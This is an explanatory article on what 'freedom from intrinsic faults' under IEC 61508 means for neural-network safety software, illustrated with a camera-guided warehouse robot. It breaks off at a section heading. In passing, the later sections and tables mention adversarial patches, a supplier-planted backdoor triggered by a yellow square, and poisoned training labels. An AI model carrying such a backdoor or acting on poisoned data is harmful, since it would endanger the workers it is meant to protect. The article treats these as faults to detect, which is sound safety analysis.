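# Freedom from intrinsic faults in neural-network software: what the term means and how it is checked

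## Software faults, functional safety and the parts of a neural network

Freedom from intrinsic faults is one of the properties that IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, calls for in software on which people's lives or health depend. An intrinsic fault is, loosely, a fault in the software itself rather than in its surroundings. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the second edition of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, in 2010. It has seven parts, and Part 3 deals with software.

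The standard developed around programs that people write line by line. People also write much of a neural network, but a training procedure computes the numbers that determine its output, often millions of them, from examples. Checking whether such software is free of faults first requires defining what counts as a fault and identifying where people can introduce one when they make a network.

### Functional safety and a warehouse robot

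The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC (2004) illustrates the distinction with an electric motor. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not an example of functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

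The same guide describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, a switch cuts the motor's power and applies a brake, and the blade stops within one second. This is the safety function, which engineers derive from a hazard analysis. A separate risk assessment determines how reliably the function has to work, which is called its safety integrity. The required reliability depends on whether the blade would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

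A camera can take the place of the switch. One example is a warehouse robot, a driverless cart that carries goods along aisles where people also walk. A camera on its front sends images to a neural network. The safety function requires that when any part of a person is within three metres of the front of the robot, the motor loses power and the brake engages, so that the robot stands still within one second. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels at most 1.5 metres in that time. The network is only one part of the safety-related system, which includes everything between the lens and the brake.

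The blade's switch reacts to a distance that anyone can measure with a ruler. The robot's engineers use a network because nobody knows how to write "a person is near" as a formula over pixel brightness.

### Fault, error and failure

Part 4 of the standard distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. In the definitions reprinted by the OPC Foundation, an industry body, a fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform a required function. In software, this condition is a defect in an artefact such as a specification, a data set, a piece of code or a trained model. An error is a discrepancy between the system's computed value and the true or correct value. A failure occurs when the system stops doing what it is required to do.

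Suppose the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each image, higher when a person is near, and a line of code should stop the robot if the number exceeds 0.5, but a programmer types 0.95 by mistake. This fault may do no harm for weeks, because most people who step in front of the robot produce outputs above 0.95. Then someone half hidden by a pallet produces an output of 0.8. The code computes "nobody near", which is an error, and the robot drives on, which is a failure. If the robot also had a laser scanner that triggered the brake in time, the error would have occurred without a failure. The definition of error that the OPC Foundation reprints has a note allowing for this case.

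IEC documents define *fault* in different ways. The 2015 entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as an *inability* to perform as required, due to an internal state, and says this results from a failure or from a deficiency in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. Under that definition, the mistyped 0.95 looks more like the deficiency behind the fault. IEC 61508 counts a condition that *may* cause trouble as a fault, whether or not it has yet done so, which makes a claim of freedom from faults stronger under that standard.

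### Random and systematic faults

Nobody can predict when a particular solder joint will crack or a memory chip will wear out, but manufacturers can count these random hardware failures over many parts and give a rate. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specifying, designing or producing the system, and it appears whenever the same conditions recur. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* notes that repair without a change to the design will usually leave the cause in place. For example, a technician who replaces the robot's computer with a new one running the same program will get the same 0.95.

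Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. A second copy of the part, the usual remedy for random failures, is less effective against such faults. For example, if one computer misses a person in an image, another running the same program on that image will miss the same person.

Systematic faults cause many incidents in practice. IEC (2022) cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44 percent of cases, in design and implementation in 15 percent, and in installation and commissioning in 6 percent, so in roughly two thirds of cases the cause was present before the system entered service. Changes after commissioning accounted for another 20 percent, and operation and maintenance for 15 percent. The sample is small (6 percent of 34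 is two incidents), but the large share of specification faults is probably not due to chance. This matters for a neural network because its specification is often the vaguest document in the project.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Each level has a numerical target. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the target is the factor by which it reduces risk. For a function that has to act more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

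| Level | Risk reduction factor, rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In an example from the IEC's 2022 overview, a hazard would kill one person every ten years without protection. A SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 lowers that to one death every 800 years, but it does not make the accident less severe.

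People step in front of the warehouse robot many times in a shift, so the right-hand column applies. If the risk assessment gives SIL 2, the stop function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of a thousand robots running continuously could still have almost one dangerous failure every six weeks.

A SIL belongs to the whole safety function, from camera to brake, so strictly no program or network has one of its own. Engineers can calculate how much the hardware contributes to the failure rate, but they mostly cannot do this for systematic faults. The introduction to Part 7, IEC (2010), states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The standard instead allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the function achieves its numerical target. Safety engineers argue about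 this rule because it infers how often a machine will fail from a record of how people worked. The standard has so much to say about the qualities of software because, where nobody can measure a failure rate, the evidence has to be about the software and how people made it.

### The software properties in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition sets out these qualities in two annexes. Annex C of Part 3 lists desirable properties of software and relates them to the techniques that help achieve them. Annex F of Part 7 defines the properties in ten tables, which follow the phases of the software lifecycle from safety requirements to final assessment. Both annexes are informative, which in a standard means that they give guidance.

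*Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists sixteen properties. Five concern the content of the work, which should be complete, correct, free from intrinsic faults (the post shortens this to "freedom from faults"), unambiguous, and simple enough to understand. Another five concern behaviour, namely predictability, timeliness, tolerance of faults, freedom from interference, and protection against a common cause that disables several parts at once. The remaining six concern checking and upkeep. People should be able to verify and validate the software, repeat the tests, identify the exact configuration tested, trace every open issue to its closure, change the software safely, and assess whether it complies. Analog Devices says these properties should emerge from the standard's more than 200 lifecycle requirements, rather than developers building them in one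 at a time.

The meaning of a property depends on the development phase. For example, a requirements specification is complete if it covers all the safety needs that earlier phases have assigned to the software, while module testing is complete if it exercises the software thoroughly enough to address every requirement in the design specification. The meaning of freedom from intrinsic faults also changes with the phase. For the requirements phase, The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, refers to intrinsic *specification* faults and includes ambiguity among them. Under the guide, developers at SIL 3 are expected to avoid these faults by using a consistent and precise notation.

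In the architecture phase, the term is freedom from intrinsic *design* faults. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) lists it for this phase alongside completeness, correctness, understandability, verifiable and testable design, fault tolerance, and defence against common cause failure. The paper reviews 83 papers on testing and verifying neural networks in safety-critical control and sorts them by these properties. Zhang and Li judge that the 2010 edition of the standard does not apply to verifying such networks because it does not recommend AI techniques. However, they found that its main testing and verification activities are still valid for networks, though most of them need new techniques. A third edition is in preparation.

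### From a requirement to a running network

A neural network is a long calculation made of small identical steps. Each artificial neuron takes some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $\phi$:

$$a = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network takes in the pixels of the camera image and outputs a single number, which the robot's code compares with 0.5. Zhang and Li divide the development of a network into six phases: requirements, selection of training and test data, choice of architecture, training, testing, and acceptance by the customer. A product like the robot adds a few steps between these phases, and people can make mistakes in any phase or step.

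The first step is the **requirement**. The three-metre rule leaves unclear whether it covers a worker lying under a shelf with one arm in the aisle, or a driver inside a forklift. If whoever wrote the rule didn't think of the forklift driver, the robot will still be wrong even if every later step is done perfectly.

Engineers then collect **data**, say 200,000 images from robots in working warehouses, and set some aside for testing. They decide where and when to record, and if they record only on day shifts, the network gets no examples of the dim light at night. If near-identical frames from one recording are in both the training set and the test set, the test will overstate the network's performance on new images.

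People also supply the **labels**. An annotator marks each image 1 if a person is within three metres and 0 if not. Annotators get tired and press the wrong key. An unclear instruction can do more damage, because a whole team may then mislabel every image of a half-hidden person in the same way.

The **architecture** is the number of layers and neurons in the network and the pattern of connections between them. For camera images, engineers usually choose a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture. They also choose the size of the input. If they shrink the image by a factor of eight in each direction to save computing time, a hand 40 pixels wide becomes five pixels wide and may be impossible to tell from a glove on a shelf.

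The **loss function** is a formula that scores each output against its label. A common choice for a yes-or-no question, with label $y$ and output $p$, is

$$L = -y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

With a person near ($y=1$), an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The formula gives the same loss for an equally bad mistake on an empty aisle, although a needless stop wastes a few seconds and a missed person may lose a leg. An engineer can give missed people more weight by multiplying the first term by ten, but may forget to do so. If people are near in only 2 percent of the images, an unweighted average loss can be small even if the network misses many of them.

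**Training** is the repeated adjustment of the weights to lower the loss. A program takes a batch of images, computes the loss, works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. People write this program, so it can contain ordinary bugs. For example, a program that shuffles the images but not their labels will train the network on mismatched pairs, and may do so without reporting an error.

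Training produces a file of **weights**. No programmer typed them, but someone chooses which of several saved files goes into the product, and can choose the wrong one.

The computer on the robot is smaller than the machines that did the training, so the file goes through **conversion**. A typical conversion replaces each 32-bit number with an 8-bit one, which can take only 256 values. If the range these values cover is badly chosen, the largest weights are cut off, and the network on the robot differs from the one the engineers tested. Finally, the **runtime**, the software that executes the network in the product, reads each camera image and does the multiplications. A common mistake here is to mix up the colour order. If the training images list red, green and blue but the camera driver delivers blue, green and red, the network receives red and blue swapped, and the software doesn't crash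 to reveal the fault.

### What people wrote and what training produced

People therefore made nearly everything in the robot's stop function: the requirement, the labelling instructions, the architecture, the loss function, the training and conversion programs, the runtime, the comparison with 0.5, and the command to the brake. The cameras recorded the images, but people selected and labelled them. Only the weights are learned. Together with the architecture, they define the learned function, which maps every possible image to a number.

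The robot's network learns only during development. Zhang and Li point out that the weights of such a network then stay fixed and its behaviour is deterministic, whereas a network that keeps learning in service needs checks while it runs. A defect in the robot's learned function is therefore a systematic fault, because the same image produces the same wrong number each time. Unlike a failing solder joint, it cannot be fixed by replacing the hardware, since a new computer with the same weights will miss the same people. The misses may still seem random on the warehouse floor because no two camera images are quite alike.

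The learned function is also hard to check because there is little to compare it with. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary chapter for safety engineers, classifies errors by what they fail to match. A requirements error is a mismatch between the specification and the world, a design error is a design that does not fulfil the requirements, and an implementation error is a system that does not fulfil its design. The mistyped 0.95 is an implementation error, because the design document has 0.5 and a reviewer can compare the two. No such document exists for the weights. Nobody decided what the four-thousandth weight in the third layer should be, and the closest text to compare it with is the sentence about three metres.

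## What "intrinsic" means, and how the word has been applied to learned models

There is nothing to compare a neural network's weights with, but if an intrinsic fault lies in the artefact itself, people should be able to find it without a second document. Whether this helps with a learned function depends on what "intrinsic" means, and people have used the word and closely related terms in several incompatible ways.

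### Faults that show without the requirements

For the architecture phase, Zhang and Li give the full names of the IEC 61508 properties as completeness "with respect to software safety requirements specification", correctness with respect to the same document, and freedom from intrinsic design faults. Only the first two names refer to another document, so the likeliest reading is that an intrinsic fault is one that a competent person can recognise by examining the artefact alone, without knowing its requirements.

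This is an inference from the names, but the advice to assessors fits it. At SIL 3, The 61508 Association expects developers to show that a specification is complete, for example with a checklist that covers all the system's safety requirements. They can show that it is correct by comparing it with a functional simulation. Both checks compare the specification with something outside it. For intrinsic specification faults, the association asks only for a consistent and precise notation. Developers who draw state machines (diagrams of a system's possible states and the events that move it between them) should state which type they are using, because the same arrow can mean different things in different types.

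Contradictions are the clearest example. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) calls requirements contradictory when it is logically impossible to satisfy them all. It repeats a case that David Harel found in the requirements for a chemical plant. One passage required the system to send the operator a message whenever it gave the signal HOT. Another required the message when the signal came with a temperature above 60 degrees. A third, elsewhere, required a message on the screen at maximum temperature, unless no operator was on site, except when the temperature was below 60 degrees. A reader can tell that something is wrong with these requirements without knowing anything about chemical plants.

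Such faults are common even in careful work. Ladkin and Sieker also describe a project in which Steven Miller and colleagues translated the requirements for an aircraft's flight guidance system into a formal notation and checked them against a model of the intended behaviour. The requirements were supposed to be complete, unambiguous and consistent, but the team changed virtually all of them. Some of the changes must have corrected plain mistakes about what the aircraft should do, so they can't all be counted as intrinsic faults. The case still suggests that careful reading is a poor way to find such faults.

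In a design, the equivalent of a contradiction is a deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other and neither continues. If the robot's camera process waits for the brake controller to report that it is ready, and the brake controller waits for a first image before reporting, the robot never starts. A race hazard is less obvious. The camera process may write a new image into memory while the network is still reading the old one, so the network receives the top half of one picture and the bottom half of another. Both are recognisable as faults without the three-metre rule. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, The 61508 Association suggests checking a model of the design for race hazards, among other things, with a model checker, a program that explores the states the design can reach.

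### Correctness, completeness and fault tolerance

A specification can be free from intrinsic faults and still be dangerous. Suppose the robot's engineers had written "one metre" throughout instead of "three metres". The document would be consistent and precise, but the robot travels up to 1.5 metres while stopping, so it would run into people. The specification would be incorrect, and an engineer could discover this only by comparing the specified distance with the braking distance.

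Completeness is harder to classify. A specification that never mentions people lying on the floor is incomplete, but a reader can't detect the omission from the text alone. If the specification lists "camera blocked" among the robot's states but gives no action for that state, the reader can see the gap, so it makes sense to count it as an intrinsic fault. Ladkin and Sieker point out that full completeness would require perfect foresight. In practice, people check the specification against a chosen set of criteria, and Ladkin and Sieker call this relative completeness. They know of no proof that the different sets of criteria in use are equivalent.

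Zhang and Li describe fault tolerance as an architecture's ability to keep the software's behaviour safe when errors occur inside or outside it. A laser scanner that also triggers the brake gives the robot some tolerance of the network's misses, but it doesn't remove any faults from the network.

The amount of evidence behind each property also varies. Annex C of Part 3 grades it at three levels of rigour, which The 61508 Association reproduces. R1 has few or no objective acceptance criteria, as in testing guided by the tester's judgement. R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a coverage measure. R3 is systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available level for SIL 4. The robot's stop function has SIL 2, so its developers could follow this guidance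 and claim freedom from intrinsic faults based on a review, while the same claim for a SIL 4 system might be based on a proof.

### The narrow reading and a file of weights

The narrow reading works well for the robot's requirements and for the code that people wrote. It is of little use for the learned function, because the standard examples of intrinsic faults, contradiction and deadlock, cannot occur there. A function gives exactly one output for each input, so it cannot contradict itself. The robot's network computes from the first layer to the last, and no part waits for a later part, so it cannot deadlock.

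Some faults do show in the file. A weight may have the value "not a number", which results from calculations such as dividing zero by zero and spreads to every later calculation that uses it. A layer may have 512 outputs where the next layer expects 256. Some neurons may have weights so negative that no image activates them, though this usually only wastes computing time. An engineer could check for all of these faults in an afternoon, but a network that passed could still miss half the people it should detect.

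To call a miss a fault, the engineer needs to know that the picture shows a person within three metres and that the robot should stop for people that close. The weights don't contain this information, so under the narrow reading the misses are a matter of correctness, and a developer could truthfully describe a useless network as free from intrinsic faults.

### Zhang and Li's reading

Zhang and Li had to decide what freedom from intrinsic faults could mean for neural networks so that they could sort 83 papers dating from 2011 to 2018. They suggest that intrinsic design faults "can be interpreted as failures derived from the design itself". They searched six digital libraries, narrowed the 950 results to 27 papers, and found the other 56 in those papers' reference lists.

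They filed ten papers under this property in the architecture phase, all on robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make the network give a wrong output. Two papers study what these inputs are like and how often they occur. Two look at networks or training methods that resist them better, and two at ways of detecting them. Two develop a defence called defensive distillation, and the last two train networks on adversarial examples so that they learn to resist them.

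The reason for the choice is that researchers had found networks of many designs vulnerable to such inputs, which suggests that the weakness comes from how networks work, and in that sense from their design, rather than from one team's carelessness. But the ten papers did not remove the weakness. Zhang and Li report that other researchers defeated the original version of defensive distillation, and that one of the detection methods is not immune to attackers who adapt to it. Some of the results also apply only to small networks or to particular kinds of network.

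Zhang and Li also warn that robustness to adversarial examples does not imply that a network is truly free from intrinsic design faults. They write that research still had to address interference other than adversarial changes, such as a drop in signal quality. For the warehouse robot, this could be dust on the lens or a failing lamp in the aisle, both of which can happen without an attack.

The definition has two weaknesses. The first is that it does not distinguish faults from failures. The mistyped 0.95 was a fault in the robot's code for weeks before it caused a failure. If intrinsic faults are failures, a product that has not yet failed is free from them, so a team could claim the property at delivery. Presumably Zhang and Li meant the conditions that lead to failures, but the difference matters because people use the phrase "free from intrinsic faults" to make a promise about the future.

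The definition also covers only faults that come from the design. It excludes labeling mistakes, such as an annotator marking a person as an empty aisle, and coding mistakes, such as a programmer swapping red and blue in the camera driver, even though both create faults that ship with the product. The ten papers do not cover errors in training data or bugs in code either, probably because Zhang and Li selected only papers on testing or verifying networks in safety-critical control. A paper on wrong labels in a public collection of photographs, or on bugs in a training library, would usually not qualify. We can therefore infer little from the absence of such faults about how important they are.

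The review also leaves the boundary with correctness unclear. Of the six papers it covers on detecting adversarial examples, it lists two under freedom from intrinsic faults and four under correctness, in the testing phase. It discusses another paper, which searches exhaustively for adversarial misclassifications, under intrinsic faults but lists it under correctness in the table of results. Zhang and Li name freedom from intrinsic faults among the four properties that have received the most attention from researchers. On the narrow reading, it had received almost none, because all these papers judge the network by whether its answers are right.

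### Faults as human mistakes

Another approach is to trace a fault to what people did. The ILO Encyclopaedia, in an article based on a 1990s draft of IEC 61508, treats systematic faults as errors made in specifying and designing a system. On this reading, the defining feature of such a fault is a mistake somebody made before the system went into service.

The British software engineer Michael Jackson, whom Ladkin and Sieker quote, divides such mistakes into three groups. In the first, the programmer's intention is right but the code does not achieve it, as with the 0.95. In the second, the code does what the programmer intended, but the intention is wrong. Jackson's example is a program that opens valve V when it should open valve W, and the robot's equivalent is a rule that nobody extended to forklift drivers. In the third, two sensible requirements combine in a way that nobody thought through.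 For example, the robot has to stop when a person is near, but a fire officer may have asked that it never stand still in a fire door. These requirements conflict when somebody approaches the robot in the doorway.

This reading covers most of what the design-based definition omits. Wrong labels, bugs in the training program and badly chosen data are all development mistakes, and a team can look for each where it occurs. This reading also fits the idea of a systematic fault.

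A network can be wrong even though nobody made an identifiable mistake. Suppose the team collected images from forty warehouses, had two people check every label, used a sensible loss function and found no bugs, but the network still misses one person in a thousand. An assessor has to settle beforehand how much data and checking a competent team should provide. Otherwise, every miss could be blamed on the team for not collecting more images of the kind the network got wrong, and the word "mistake" would explain nothing. This reading therefore needs a standard of care, and people are still arguing about what that standard is for neural networks.

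### Code and model

Engineers could also apply different tests to different parts of the software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts unchanged ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on using AI in safety functions. The report treats models separately from the technology that creates and executes them, and includes an annex on how IEC 61508-3 applies to the technology elements.

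The routine that multiplies the weights by the pixel values shows why this is useful. It does the same arithmetic in a warehouse robot as in a machine that sorts apples. Engineers can specify it exactly without mentioning people or pallets and compare its results with the right answers, so the ordinary requirements for safety software suit it. The weights, however, are useful only for one task, and whether they are any good depends on what happens in warehouses.

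The report explains why the usual approach is difficult to apply to learned models. If a scientific law connects the inputs to the outputs, engineers can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model and show that it is compatible with the safety requirements. People often use machine learning because no such law is available. The report lists the lack of a specification written in advance as one of the problems of verification. It also states that if the training data do not cover important cases, the models derived from them are incorrect. Adding more examples can make matters worse, because common cases may outweigh rare ones that are just as real. If the robot's engineers add another 100,000 images of people walking upright in good light, the few images of people crouching will count for less.

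In this sense, whether a model is "incorrect" depends on the world. A model that fits all 200,000 of its images perfectly is still incorrect if people in warehouses crouch and none of the images shows a person crouching. To discover this, someone has to know about warehouses, because examining the model and its data cannot reveal it.

In practice, some of the code also depends on the task. The comparison with 0.5 is a line of code, but the right threshold depends on how bad a missed person is compared with a needless stop. The loss function is a formula in a program, but the decision to count missed people ten times is specific to this robot. Engineers convert the weights to 8-bit numbers with a general-purpose program, but they usually choose the range of values by running sample images through the network. So instead of separating code from weights, it is better to ask whether someone could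 specify each part without knowing what the product is for. The narrow reading and the usual tests of correctness give definite results for the parts that can be specified this way, while the rest need evidence about the task.

### Functional insufficiency

A robot may also miss people when every part of it works as designed. For example, a person in dark overalls stands in a dark aisle, and the camera records an almost uniform patch of black. The camera meets its specifications, the code has no bugs, the labels are right, and the network computes what its weights define. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a performance limit that causes harm even though nothing is broken. The idea comes mainly from the car industry, where ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality and a separate standard covers faults in a car's electronics.

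Whether such a limit is also a fault under IEC 61508 depends on how one interprets *abnormal* in the standard's definition. If every network of this size, trained on this amount of data, misses about one person in a thousand, an engineer who compares the network with others like it will consider that rate normal and attribute the misses to an insufficiency rather than a fault. An engineer who judges the network against its requirement will attribute them to a fault, because the network is required to stop for people and missing some of them reduces its ability to do so.

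The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A programmer can correct a swapped colour channel, but for a dark aisle the company may have to install lamps, add a laser scanner, or keep the robots out at night. A manufacturer could also abuse the distinction by calling every miss it cannot explain an insufficiency, and so keep claiming that its software is free from faults however many accidents occurred. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to state the limits of performance before the robots go into service, such as the lowest light level at which the network works. A miss inside those limits would then count against the manufacturer.

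Zhang and Li expected the early version of ISO 21448 to help little with networks that drive a car on their own, because its guidance covered only systems that assist a human driver. But the concept does not depend on how much a human supervises, and it describes the robot in the dark aisle well.

### Systematic or random

A trained network's misses don't clearly fit either of the standard's two groups of failures, systematic and random. Engineers who call them systematic point out that the same image always gives the same output. Those who call them random reply that nobody can state the conditions under which the network fails, whereas one can for a mistyped threshold. Engineers can usually give only a frequency, which is how they describe the failures of a relay.

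Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates the network from the images that reach it. Let $F$ be the set of all images on which the network is wrong. Once training is over, this set is fixed. Let $X$ be the image that the camera happens to record when a person is near. The probability of a miss is then

$$p = P(X \in F)$$

All the randomness in this formula comes from $X$, which depends on where people walk, what they wear and how the light falls. The set $F$ is fixed. Ordinary programs have such a set too. For the robot with the mistyped threshold, $F$ includes the images of people that produce an output between 0.5 and 0.95, and an engineer can describe $F$ in one line. Nobody has found a short description of $F$ for the learned function.

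The general position of IEC 61508 is that the probability of systematic failures cannot be quantified, but Part 7 includes an informative annex on a probabilistic approach to the integrity of existing software. The 61508 Association describes how developers can use records of past operation as evidence in a "proven-in-use" argument, which treats software much like hardware. Developers must keep auditable records of how many copies are running, and sales of untraceable licences do not count. They also need a database of reported faults and an estimate of how many faults went unreported. The earlier use must resemble the planned use. Developers must then compare the resulting failure rate with the figures for the SIL and state how confident they are in that rate.

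The numbers for the robot are large but not hopeless. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the SIL 2 limit of $10^{-6}$ per hour, the company needs $e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05$ at that limit, which gives

$$T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3\text{ million hours}$$

without one dangerous failure. A single robot would take about 342 years. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days. Somebody would also have to be sure of noticing every failure, including those in which the person stepped aside in time.

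Retraining is a bigger obstacle than the number of hours. If developers want to pool the histories of several versions, The 61508 Association expects a quantitative justification for treating them as one release. They may be able to provide one when a programmer has changed three lines, but retraining a network changes nearly all its weights, and the new network may miss people whom the old one detected. The 125 days would probably have to start again. They would probably also have to start again if the robots moved to a cold store where everyone wears a padded hood, because $p$ depends on the images as much as on the network.

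Engineers who call the misses random are also tempted to use the remedies for random hardware failures. Suppose 1 percent of the people who come near the robot are half hidden. A network misses one in ten of these and nobody else, so it misses one person in a thousand overall. The company adds a second, separately trained network with the same miss rate. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same person once in a million encounters. But both have trouble with half-hidden people. Even if their misses within that group are independent, both fail in 1 percent × 10 percent × 10 percent of encounters, which is one in ten thousand. The second network makes the robot safer, but both networks miss the same person a hundred times more often than they would if all their misses were independent. Zhang and Li found no method among their 83 papers for identifying such common causes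 or defending against them.

So the misses are systematic in origin, but engineers can still measure how often they occur. A measured rate may support a SIL claim for the robot under the conditions of the measurement. It can't support a claim of *freedom* from faults, because $F$ could still contain billions of images after three million hours without a miss.

### Six cases from the warehouse

The readings differ most clearly when applied to particular cases. In the first, the robot misses one person. In the second, an annotator labels one image of a person as an empty aisle. In the third, an engineer forgets to give missed people ten times the weight in the loss function. The fourth is an adversarial example, in which someone sticks a carefully printed patch on a jacket and the network no longer detects the wearer. In the fifth, a supplier has planted a backdoor that makes the network report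 an empty aisle whenever a small yellow square is in view. The sixth concerns the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. The team trained the network once, and with most other seeds it would have missed far fewer people.

| Case | Visible in the artefact alone | Derived from the design (Zhang and Li) | Human mistake in development | Specific to the task | Functional insufficiency |
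|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed person | No | Yes, if the network's design is the cause | Only if someone can trace it to a mistake | Yes | Yes, if every part works as designed |
| Mislabelled image | Only if the data contradict themselves | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong loss function | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adversarial example | Disputable | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Disputable |
| Backdoor | No | Unclear | No, it is deliberate | Yes | No |
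| Unlucky random seed | No | Unclear | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

None of the six cases gets a yes in every column. No single column settles them all, and the entry in the task column is the same for all six because each concerns what the robot should do about people. Engineers can separate general-purpose code from the model to see where the ordinary rules work, but none of the six cases falls in that area. The camera driver's swapped colours would, because anyone can specify the order of three colours without knowing what the camera is for.

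The mislabelled image shows why a claim has to specify which artefact it covers. The wrong label is a fault in the data set even if it doesn't affect the network. One wrong label among 200,000 may leave the network's decisions unchanged, in which case the learned function has no fault resulting from it. Finding the wrong label normally requires the picture and the labelling instruction. If the data set contains the same picture twice, once with label 1 and once with label 0, a simple program can find the contradiction without either, although it can't determine which label is wrong.

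The adversarial example is the hardest case for the narrow reading because it resembles a contradiction inside the network. Two pictures that look the same to a person get outputs on opposite sides of 0.5. However, the three-metre rule itself requires some pairs of this kind. A person at 2.99 metres and the same person at 3.01 metres give almost identical pictures, and the rule requires a stop only for the nearer one. To call the adversarial pair a fault, the engineer has to add a requirement that the patch on the jacket should make no difference, which is so obvious that nobody would think to write it down.

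A backdoor is hard to classify under the reading based on mistakes. The supplier did what it intended, so there is no error on Jackson's scheme, unless one blames the company for accepting the network without checking it. The broader definition of a fault as a defect that can lead to a failure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Most people would hesitate to call the unlucky seed a mistake, since no seed is better than another before training. One could argue that a competent team trains several networks and compares them, but that argument again needs a standard of care.

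The narrow definition best fits the standard's own names. Under it, an intrinsic fault is one that someone can recognise by examining the artefact alone, without its requirements. For the robot, this covers contradictory labels, deadlocks and broken weight files, while a failure to detect a person falls under correctness. Most people who read "free from intrinsic faults" in a safety document will suppose that somebody has also looked for wrong labels, bugs in the training program and people whom the network does not detect. A developer who uses the phrase should therefore state which artefacts it covers and whether it includes faults that can be found only by comparison with the requirements or with the warehouse.

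## How errors in training data become faults in the model

Training data specify much of what a learned function should do, as a requirements document does for ordinary software. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted describes the selection of training data, together with the loss function, as a replacement for a formal specification of behaviour. For example, the requirement that the warehouse robot stop for a crouching worker is recorded only as images of crouching people with the label 1. If annotators gave those images the label 0, the network learns to keep driving.

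Whether an error in the training data becomes a fault in the model depends largely on whether the rest of the data contradict it, because training fits the weights to many examples at once. An error in a specification usually produces a wrong program, because a programmer implements every sentence of it.

### Kinds of data error

A data set has its own specification, which lists the scenes to record and the rules for labeling them. A record that departs from the specification is a fault in the data set. If the specification itself is incomplete or wrong, the network can learn the wrong thing even from data that follow it exactly.

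| Error | Example from the warehouse | Where the defect lies |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | A tired annotator presses the wrong key, equally often in both directions | Data set |
| One-sided noise | Annotators overlook people at the edge of the image but rarely report people who aren't there | Data set |
| Errors confined to a subgroup | Every wheelchair user has the label 0 | Data set if the instruction covers wheelchair users, otherwise its specification |
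| Missing cases | There are no images from the night shift | Specification if nobody asked for night images, otherwise data set |
| Duplicates and leakage | 300 near-identical frames show one worker, some in the training set and some in the test set | Data set if the specification says how to thin and split recordings, otherwise the specification |
| Poisoning | A supplier adds images of people with a yellow square and the label 0 | Data set |

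How a team should look for the defect depends on the entry in the last column. A second annotator can catch a wrong key press, but not an error caused by a poor instruction that both annotators follow, because their labels will agree.

Engineers cannot rely on a network to handle cases missing from its training data, although one that has never seen a purple jacket will probably still detect the person wearing it. The technical report goes slightly too far in saying that a network cannot learn what is not in the data. It gives four criteria for the data. Every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis should have examples, the examples should cover all reasonable variations of it, and there should be enough of them. The fourth criterion is that results stay stable when an input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant, which an engineer can check only by running the model. The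 Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) adds two sources of inputs that are easy to forget: failures elsewhere in the system and deliberate attacks. If the robot's engineers wiped the lens before every recording, their data contain no examples of failures such as a dirty lens.

Duplicates give some examples more weight than others in training. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300 images of one worker in ten seconds. If the data set has 4,000 images with a person nearby, this worker appears in 7.5 percent of them. Annotation tools often copy a label from one frame to the next, so one wrong key press can produce 300 wrong labels that reinforce each other.

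Leakage from the training set into the test set distorts the measured error but does not change the weights. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 percent of new images, and a fifth of the test images are near-copies of training images, which it always gets right. The measured error is then 4 percent. Leakage can still lead to a fault in the product if the team uses the test score to choose among saved versions of the weights, because memorising training images raises that score.

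### The effect of wrong labels on a yes-or-no decision

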